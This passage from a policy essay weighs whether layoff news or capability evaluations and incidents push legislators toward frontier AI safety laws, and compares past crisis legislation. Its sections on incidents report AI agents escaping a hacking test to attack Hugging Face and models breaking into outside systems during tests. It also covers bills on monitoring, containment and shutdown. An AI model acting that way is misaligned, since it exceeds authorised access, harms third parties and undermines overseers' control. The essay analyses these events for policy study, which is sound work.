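The sponsors mostly relied on predictions, and cited layoffs as evidence that these were starting to come true. They kept doing this when experts told them the damage was still small. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, testified that early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. She said data on young workers in exposed occupations suggested slower hiring more than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out. Banks, who chaired the hearing, still argued for his PREPARE Act, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

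Some evidence points the other way. PYMNTS reported in March 2026 that early labour data had prompted lawmakers to consider measures beyond better data collection. It cited research led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to their peers. That decline had already happened, though it was less dramatic than a mass layoff. But PYMNTS's claim about what prompted the lawmakers is its own interpretation, and the dates alone can't confirm it.

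Forecasts also depend on what AI can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, said in a July 2026 statement that AI might transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. One signatory, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, has long doubted the grander predictions about AI and productivity. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), he said that the acceleration in AI models' abilities around the start of 2026 had surprised him, and that AI could definitely do 10% of jobs within ten years. He still thought Amodei's forecast was unrealistic.

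Acemoglu changed his mind partly because of what the models could do, and he expressed the change in terms of jobs. If legislators listen to people like him, evidence about capabilities may be reaching them through economists. That would weaken the first premise, which relies on a contrast between economic news and capability evaluations. It would also weaken the case for waiting, because economists can forecast job losses before they happen.

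Revenue and productivity figures seem to have prompted no bill. Sanders's fund comes closest. Newsday described it in the context of AI companies nearing trillion-dollar valuations, and his estimate of the fund's size depends on those valuations. But a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, not a revenue figure, and Sanders uses sales only to decide which companies owe the tax. Budd welcomed productivity growth when he introduced the Workforce Transparency Act, and wanted more data on it. Company revenue could still matter later, since legislators can tax it.

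### When employers blame AI for other cuts

Luka describes two employers who talked about AI but had other reasons to keep staff numbers down. In February 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said his company had stopped hiring engineers because AI agents could work alongside its existing staff. Activist investors had been pressing Salesforce for years to raise profit margins. The Trump administration also spoke of automation as it shrank the federal workforce, but it had openly planned to cut agencies whose work it opposed. AI may still have played a part in both cases.

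An employer can honestly attribute layoffs to AI and still be wrong about what the technology can do. Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal* mentions a study of companies that dismissed people for AI-related reasons, then began to rehire them when the technology fell short. The managers presumably believed that AI could do the work. A tally of layoff announcements would still include those workers, even though the companies soon rehired them or hired others like them.

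The Clarity Act would not make counts of AI layoffs reliable, because it asks employers to report layoffs "substantially due to" AI without defining "substantially". A law that puts extra requirements on layoffs attributed to AI could also lead companies to avoid attributing them to AI. Under SB 951, a Californian employer who admitted that AI was behind a layoff would have to give 30 more days' notice than one who called it a reorganisation. The number of layoffs attributed to AI, which is now implausibly high, could then become too low.

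Some advocates have already taken the layoff numbers at face value. In Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that more than 100,000 Americans had "already lost their jobs due to AI-driven layoffs". Employers may well have attributed that many cuts to AI, but that doesn't show AI caused them. The same announcement called for better data on the question.

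An error like this could damage a safety organisation's credibility, because it already asks legislators to believe claims about dangerous models that they can't easily check. An opponent who finds a company on its list that rehired everyone can use the mistake against all its other claims. The weaker claim, about what employers say, would be safer but less striking.

Exaggerating AI's progress could also help opponents of regulation. Luka argues that officials and companies used the prospect of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks, to justify deregulation as well as layoffs. A legislator who believes that AI is already replacing workers on a huge scale may conclude that the country must not slow AI development.

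### How many of the bills would constrain frontier models

The record gives little evidence that economic news moves legislators towards frontier safety laws. This section covers fourteen bills about AI and jobs: the six in GovAI's review, Reyes's in California, the three later bills on data and training, and the four from Sanders, Casar, Kelly and Wyden. Thirteen of them would leave companies free to build and train models as they do now, and none would require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities. Taxes might leave companies with less money for training, but that is a weak and uncertain limit.

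A tax that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in *Warren for TIME* (2026) might do slightly more. It would apply to the energy that AI data centres use, so it would presumably make both training and everyday use more expensive. She proposed it in an article, not a bill, and her stated purpose was to raise money to invest in people.

Of the fourteen proposals, only Sanders's fund could constrain AI development, if its managers chose to. Sanders said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A seven-member commission, with one seat for an AI safety expert, would vote the public's shares and would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and financial solvency. With half of the votes, the commission could probably block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders.

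But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train a model. The commission would have to work through the board of directors, and the safety expert would have one vote in seven. The commission would also have a reason not to interfere, since slower growth at the companies would reduce the annual payments to the public. The fund would therefore give it a means of control but no criteria for when to use it.

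In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a separate bill to ban superintelligence and made a different argument for it. Sanders warned that such a system could act independently of human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Also in September, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, who had sponsored the training tax credit in February, announced a bill on AI agents. They cited the Hugging Face break-in, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

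A jobs bill may therefore help safety groups find sponsors, even if it does nothing about AI models. It is hard to say whether concern about jobs led these members to AI safety or they were simply interested in AI. Hawley's history suggests the second, since he released a broad framework for regulating AI in 2023, two years before his layoff bill, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*

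Congress also handles jobs and AI safety in different committees. The Clarity Act went to a committee on labour, which has no obvious reason to write rules for testing models, while the main House bill on frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had covered both subjects in one 269-page draft, but they split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, Obernolte said that Congress could recombine the bills for a vote in December. Such a package is probably the most realistic way for worry about jobs to help pass a safety rule, because a member who wanted the training money would also have to vote for the tests.

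The next Congress may be more willing to act. When House Democrats met in July to discuss AI, the main subjects were jobs, energy and child safety, a senior aide told Guggenheim. Many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait for the new Congress before publishing a text on frontier models. Democrats will now have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, though most bills need 60 votes there. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Without such a panel, the response to news of layoffs will probably stay with committees that can offer retraining and benefits but cannot set rules on how companies build models.

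## What officials did after capability tests and AI incidents

Congress considered frontier safety bills in 2026, but news of layoffs had little to do with them. The bills' sponsors spoke mostly about how fast AI was advancing and about agents that had broken into another company's computers. Financial regulators in several countries also acted on reports of what a single model could do. These responses are the main evidence against the premise that economic signals move officials more than capability evaluations do. But officials mostly issued warnings, opened inquiries and collected promises, which weakens that evidence.

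### The window after ChatGPT

An earlier burst of attention followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which was neither kind of news. Safety organisations saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it. Two years later, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concluded that the window had been too small for their ambitions. California's SB 1047 had failed, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

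Leicht blames the timing and the warnings. Advocates wanted rules for abilities that models did not yet have, so companies would have faced the paperwork immediately, with the benefits years away. Politicians also remembered the most frightening scenarios without the caveats. Some overestimated how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models were of limited use for this. Leicht thinks advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible. This resembles the argument for waiting for economic signals, but he means waiting for evidence of danger. He accepts that his view is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

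Leicht counted government institutes that test advanced models as the period's main success, because they built up expertise and met little opposition. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was in a position to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when the model appeared.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed how good Mythos was at finding flaws in computer systems, and the AI Security Institute published a cyber evaluation of the model. Regulators believed Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.

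Officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model within days. By 12 April the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, were in urgent talks with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Reuters (2026). The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada had already held emergency sessions. Wall Street banks had begun testing the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

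Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England met on 22 April to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model and declared the industry "prepared". But on 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned that the best models were already better than a skilled human at cyberattacks, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). Anthropic also agreed, at the request of the Bank's governor, to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on the weaknesses Mythos had found.

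British financial regulators told firms to strengthen their defences but said they were not looking to regulate AI in the sector because the technology was changing so quickly, according to Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026), *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*. The European Central Bank went a little further and gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

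These officials were persuaded without layoffs, which is clear evidence against the first premise as it applies to regulators. They were also unusually receptive, because bank supervisors already have a duty to worry about cyberattacks and handle evidence like a list of software flaws every week. A chart of task lengths would probably not have got the governor of the Bank of England on the phone. The officials made demands only of banks. Financial regulators have little power over how Anthropic trains or releases a model, so none of this amounted to a frontier safety law.

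### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident, unlike the Mythos evaluation, had a victim. Agents running on two OpenAI models left a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July.

This was a fairly mild warning shot. AI clearly caused it, which was one of Cappelen and colleagues' conditions, but it killed nobody, and OpenAI could respond by promising a fix, as Sterri and Skjelbred predicted companies would. The improvements it listed include stronger isolation for its research systems and more monitoring of its models during tests.

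The incident also became public only because companies disclosed it. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into several outside systems during tests in 2026, and that some of the organisations never noticed. An attack can't become a focusing event if nobody reports it, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents would also give advocates more opportunities to advance their proposals.

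The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reuters, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, called this the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. An FTC official told Reuters that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent. The investigation had reportedly been going on for months, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, so it may have begun before the attack. The commission plans to demand information from METR as well as from the companies. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. That would discourage careless testing, but it might also discourage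 testing in general. Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios.

### OpenAI, Trump and the White House accord

On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". Lehane cites OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, but not layoffs or revenue.

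OpenAI's change of mind matters because organised industry opposition helped close the policy window after ChatGPT. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to change, since it had just admitted to a serious breach and a company that expects regulation benefits from helping to write it. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, and he prefers one national set of standards to many state ones. His explanation for the change may be true, but a company in OpenAI's position would probably give it even if it were false.

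On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. On 14 September Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

Fifteen days after that, he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks each company for controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to see that problems get fixed. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties,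 doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

The White House has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. One aim is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is roughly what happened in the July attack. So a president who had dismissed the danger adopted a response to it within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. He was also facing an election and a public that wanted control over AI, and only days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with government websites, including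 the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

The accord could help pass a frontier safety law, because it gives legislators a list of four measures that the companies have already accepted and says it may make sense to turn them into law. But it could also end the chance to pass one, as a retraining bill might, by letting officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

### The frontier safety bills

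On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest, and would require more of bigger companies. They would have to document their models, manage risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

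The bill was not a response to the attack, despite its timing. Obernolte and Trahan had taken it from the Great American AI Act, the broad draft they published in June, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This is probably why Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June. Obernolte's stated reasons were that AI was advancing rapidly and that developers needed clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The attack did prompt other members to seek additions to the bill. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER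 Act*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, appeared on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a catastrophic incident. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

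Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and a system counts only if the company offers it to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A bill written in response to that attack would surely have covered it, so Lieu and Moran had probably written most of theirs before they heard of it. Two days would also have been very little time to write a bill.

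The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler announced seven weeks after the disclosure, is the bill that most clearly came from the attack. It is milder than the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents, and guidelines for organisations on tracking them and checking who built them. Two other bills, one from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and one from Trahan, would let victims sue when an AI agent hacks them, which would give companies a financial reason to contain their agents without regulating training.

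The bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September goes much further than any of these. It would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Associated Press reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill and that it is unlikely to pass. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without permission and the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had arguably already shown the first of these abilities.

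Sterri and Skjelbred expected anger over lost jobs to be the most promising route to a ban. But two progressive legislators proposed one in Congress when unemployment was about 4.2%, arguing that people might lose control of AI. They did not need mass layoffs to propose it, though passing it might well require something on that scale.

Senators were also reviving an AI safety bill that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced in 2023. By September 2026, the two were revising it with Ted Cruz, a Republican. Drafts would make companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause, according to a Politico report that WLRN describes.

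### State laws and British briefings

In the United States, only states have passed frontier safety laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act the same year, and Illinois has SB 315. Lehane, whose company says it supported all three, treats them as common safeguards that Congress could eventually adopt.

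Neither kind of news had much influence on California's law, which Newsom signed before Amazon's layoffs and well before Mythos or the Hugging Face attack. Legislators had failed with SB 1047 a year earlier and returned with this narrower bill. By 9 September 2026 the legislature had also passed the four bills OpenAI endorsed. Two would set up a system of independent assessors and auditors for AI, a third would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and the fourth would protect children who use companion chatbots. Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that Newsom had ordered faster work on a state law providing for independent oversight of AI companies.

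A federal law could weaken state AI laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Advocates who celebrated the original bill because it was ready when the opportunity came might have lost ground on state regulation in California and Illinois.

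In Britain, a campaign group persuaded politicians without a news event to help it. Since late 2024, ControlAI has been briefing British parliamentarians on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Extinction risk was the message that did worst in Social Change Lab's trial, and ControlAI led with it before AI had visibly affected British unemployment. Politicians who are willing to meet a campaigner are probably easier to persuade than those who aren't, and signing a statement is easy. The government's AI update of September 2026 still did not list a frontier AI bill. Even so, the signatures suggest that legislators can come to take extinction risk seriously after a half-hour briefing, without layoffs to prompt them.

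### After the midterms

By early December, no federal frontier safety bill had become law. Saxena reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, but that none had reached the floor. Legislators still had not agreed on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

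House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post, and he wants a vote on his bill before the old Congress ends on 3 January. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte, and planned to add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate incidents and advise Congress when they happen. Nobody explained the July attack to members, but with the caucus they would have colleagues ready to explain the next one.

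Leicht had expected something like this. Early in 2026, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, he predicted deadlock until the midterms, then a brief window for legislation that would close when candidates began campaigning for the 2028 presidential primaries, probably in late 2027. He thought legislators would mostly want to be seen doing something about AI, and would drop a clever frontier policy if it got in the way of their priorities. He advised building frontier rules into subjects voters already cared about, such as child safety and work. This partly supports using economic news, since jobs were one of several subjects he thought useful. But he wrote before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack, when standalone frontier bills had less support.

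The AI measures closest to becoming law in December would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but would not restrict model development. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that three such bills had been in preparation for months. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive had been close to a woman whom US intelligence considered a Chinese agent, and the company's influence in Washington collapsed. Because the bills were ready, they could be added to the defence package five weeks later.

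### The events compared

| Event | Kind of signal | What followed | Time taken | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | New product | Biden's executive order; government testing institutes | About a year | Order cancelled; Britain's institute still testing models |
| Forecasts and news of job losses, from May 2025 | Mostly forecasts, with layoffs as support | Fourteen labour and tax measures | More than five months from Amodei's forecast to the first federal bill; eight days from Amazon's layoffs | No federal bill is law |
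| State campaigns, 2024–2026 | No single event | Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | A year from SB 1047's failure to SB 53 | Law |
| Mythos evaluations, April 2026 | Capability evaluation | Emergency meetings, joint British warning, European deadline for banks | Days for the meetings; about a month for the warning | No new rules for AI developers |
| Hugging Face attack, disclosed July 2026 | Warning shot during a capability evaluation | Stop Rogue AI Act; more urgent FTC inquiry; White House accord | Seven weeks for the bill; ten for the accord | Bill pending; accord voluntary |
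| Rapid AI progress and warnings about control, summer 2026 | Capabilities and expert opinion | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act, Sanders–Casar ban | No clear starting date | Pending |
| Nvidia scandal, October 2026 | Political scandal | Chip export bills added to the defence bill | Five weeks | Close to passing |

Frontier safety measures followed tests and incidents, while labour and tax measures followed job news. The dates can't establish that tests and incidents did more than job news to advance safety measures because, as with the autumn polls, the events came too close together to separate their effects. Nobody can observe what the same Congress would have done with only one of them.

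The intervals are also unreliable, because legislators often write a bill first and then wait for an occasion to announce it. The FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure but did not result from it. The events are also a biased sample, because testers publish many evaluations that no minister hears of, and comparing only the famous ones makes evaluations look more persuasive than they usually are. The same bias affects layoffs to a lesser degree, since many of them also lead to no bill.

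The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify. It began as a capability evaluation and ended in a break-in, and the Stop Rogue AI Act's sponsors cited the break-in, not the test scores. Congress might have ignored the same agents' results on a hacking benchmark if advocates had published them in June. The Mythos case is a better test of how officials respond to evaluations alone. Bank supervisors, who can't pass laws, acted fastest in that case.

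## What past crises show about prepared proposals

The chip export bills moved quickly because members had already written them, which fits the fourth premise. gabsherm bases the same idea on three larger American cases: the bank rescue of 2008, the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. gabsherm calls it a hypothesis and plans to test it in later essays. In all three cases, people in government had done some of the work beforehand, though sometimes less than gabsherm suggests. The table adds the Great Depression, which is closer to AI job loss, and a school shooting after which prepared bills failed.

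| Event | What existed beforehand | Who held it | Time to enactment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | A memo with four ways to rescue banks | US Treasury | 18 days | A three-page bill grew to more than 100 pages, with oversight |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Surveillance powers that officials had long wanted | Justice Department | 45 days | Congress limited detention and gave many powers an expiry date |
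| SolarWinds hack becomes public, December 2020 | A recommendation for a national reporting law | A commission that Congress had created | 15 months | Companies got 72 hours to report instead of 24, and escaped daily fines |
| Wall Street crash, October 1929 | State relief schemes and, later, emergency banking plans | States and Hoover's Treasury | About 40 months to the first New Deal laws | Congress turned state schemes into national ones |
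| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Wider background checks and a ban on assault weapons | Members of Congress | Never; the Senate rejected both after four months | Sponsors narrowed the checks and still lost |

### The bank rescue of 2008

In February 2008 the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work with the Federal Reserve on ways to deal with the worsening financial crisis, according to Brookings (2018). Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo with four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans that it guaranteed. In April the two advisers and Paulson presented the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

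Swagel (2009) recalls that Treasury officials were considering a $500 billion fund but saw no prospect that Congress would approve it while the economy was still growing. Paulson and Bernanke could have proposed it only by announcing that the financial system was close to collapse, and "by then it could well be too late". Advocates who wait for economic signals about AI have the same difficulty.

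Congress finally acted in response to a very fast economic signal. Between 5 and 19 September, investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds, which many companies relied on for short-term loans. The interest rate on one kind of overnight loan rose from 2.4% to 5.7% in five days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he would have stopped lending and probably laid people off within three weeks. Unemployment was only about 6%, and most of its rise to 10% came after the law. The closest AI equivalent would be a crash in the value of AI companies, and Congress might well respond by rescuing the industry.

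gabsherm writes that the rescue was built around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This seems to merge two documents. The memo dates from the spring, but Treasury officials wrote the three-page bill in the days after Lehman failed and sent it to Congress on 20 September. Paulson asked for $700 billion and wanted to keep courts from reviewing his decisions. Congress added judicial review, limits on executive pay and an oversight panel, and released the money in stages. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, then passed a revised version on 3 October.

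Paulson had presented the fund mainly as a way to buy bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks of the law's passage, the Treasury committed $250 billion to buying shares in banks, which was the memo's third option. The memo seems to have helped less as a draft than by letting officials compare the alternatives in advance, so that they could switch between them. But it didn't give them a settled plan, and six months after the law passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was.

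Two smaller laws from the same year fit the fourth premise better. On 13 July, Paulson asked for emergency powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which backed much of the mortgage market. His request included powers for their regulator that the administration had sought for years, and Congress passed the package in 17 days. The regulator took over both companies in September. Swagel says nobody had expected to need that power so soon.

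The other law was a stimulus that President Bush's officials proposed in early January and Bush signed in mid-February. It closely followed a sketch by his chief economic adviser, Edward Lazear, and passed months before the panic, in response to signs that the economy was weakening. Swagel thinks it moved quickly partly because congressional leaders had achieved little in their first year in power and wanted a success. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 may feel similar pressure, though tax rebates are much easier to agree on than rules for an industry.

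### Surveillance powers and cyberattack reports

The Justice Department circulated its draft of the PATRIOT Act about a week after the September 11 attacks. Officials had wanted many of the powers for years, such as wiretaps that follow an intelligence target from phone to phone. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* points out that Congress acted long before any investigation of the attacks was complete. The department wanted to indefinitely detain foreigners it suspected of terrorism, but Congress required it to charge them or begin deportation within seven days. Congress also set more than a dozen of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

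One of those powers, in section 215, let investigators obtain business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned in 2013. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the act in the House, said this went far beyond what he had intended, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section didn't authorise it. Congress had renewed the power several times by then, always with a new expiry date. Because the power was due to expire again in 2015, Congress had to vote on it, and that vote ended the bulk collection.

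An expiry date protects advocates against their own drafting mistakes. It also means that the law needs supporters in Congress years later, when Downs would expect the public to have lost interest.

The cyber law took much longer. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study defence against cyberattacks, published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting incidents. Nine months later the public learned that hackers had broken into government agencies and companies through software from the firm SolarWinds.

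After the SolarWinds hack was disclosed, senators proposed that companies report attacks within 24 hours or face daily fines. Negotiators dropped the measure from the 2021 defence bill, and the law that passed in March 2022 gives companies 72 hours and relies on subpoenas. Congress acted 15 months after the SolarWinds disclosure, ten months after a criminal gang's attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, and three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. How quickly it responded therefore depends on which event prompted the law.

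The reporting duty also could not begin until an agency wrote a detailed rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. An AI safety law that left its details to an agency could be delayed for years in the same way.

According to gabsherm, the government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations over five years. Much of this did not depend on the SolarWinds hack. Both chambers had approved about two dozen of the recommendations in the annual defence bill shortly before the breach became public. Commission members who sat in Congress could put its proposals into a bill that passes every year.

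### What outsiders contributed

gabsherm acknowledges that all three laws came from relationships inside government. A department or an official commission can put a text in front of legislators within days, and they will take it seriously. Few charities can do that.

Outsiders still influenced what the insiders wrote. Swagel says the Treasury's memo grew out of advice from people in the financial markets, who kept telling officials to buy the banks' bad assets. These advisers stood to gain a great deal from the purchases. In an AI crisis, the first outsiders officials called would probably be the AI companies, which have already helped set the terms of the White House accord. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

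The Solarium Commission shows a more open route, because an expert on such a body can get an idea into an official document without holding office. Its members included a power company's chief executive and think-tank researchers as well as four members of Congress. One of the jobs bills, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would create a commission on AI and work, but that commission could do its job without any members who know about frontier models.

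Senator Elizabeth Warren set the best precedent for somebody with only an idea. In 2007, as a Harvard law professor, she published an article proposing a safety regulator for mortgages and credit cards. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed.

The economist Martin Feldstein was less successful during the emergency. Treasury officials studied his plan to give homeowners government loans that they would still owe if they gave up their homes, but dropped it because politicians had little interest in spending money on homeowners. These two cases are weak evidence that an outside group has a better chance of influencing the slower lawmaking that follows an emergency than the emergency law.

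A plan can also win support just by being available. *The Milton Friedman Model* quotes Timothy Geithner, who helped to run the financial rescue, as saying "Plan beats no plan." In late 2008, the agency that insures bank deposits proposed to cover half of a lender's loss if a mortgage went bad after the lender had reduced the payments. Swagel thought this would mainly benefit lenders. He claims that Warren privately accepted that banks would gain more than homeowners, and he thinks she supported the plan because it seemed to be the only one on offer. Swagel's department had a rival plan, so he wasn't neutral, but if he is right, legislators may adopt a poor AI proposal for the same reason.

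### From the 1929 crash to the New Deal

These emergencies were sudden, whereas job losses from AI would probably build up over months or years, as they did in the Great Depression. Unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 9% in 1930 and 25% in 1933, passing Hall's two-point threshold within roughly a year. Voters reacted about when he would expect, and the Republicans lost around 50 House seats in November 1930.

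Major laws had to wait for a new president. In 1931 Herbert Hoover refused to sign Senator Robert Wagner's bill for a national system of employment offices. Congress passed a similar bill in June 1933, three months after Franklin Roosevelt took office. Even if advocates win over the new Democratic Congress, President Trump may likewise block their bills until January 2029.

Roosevelt's first law, which dealt with failing banks, passed in one day. Officials from Hoover's Treasury had been working on emergency measures and stayed to help write the law. Other programmes grew from state experiments. New York set up a relief agency in 1931, and its director, Harry Hopkins, went on to run the federal one. Wisconsin passed unemployment insurance in 1932, three years before the Social Security Act encouraged every state to do so.

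Nearly all of this work took place after the crash. Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that no major American economic policy of the modern era was built before the disruption it addressed. This is a problem for the fourth premise. In a three-week panic, Congress can pass only what someone has already more or less thought through, but a slump that lasts years gives everyone time to write bills. If AI job losses are slow, drafting early gives a smaller advantage, and labour groups will have time to catch up. Early drafting would then matter mostly because the danger from AI models might arrive before Congress acts, and a delay of 40 months is far longer than the 15 the timing example allowed.

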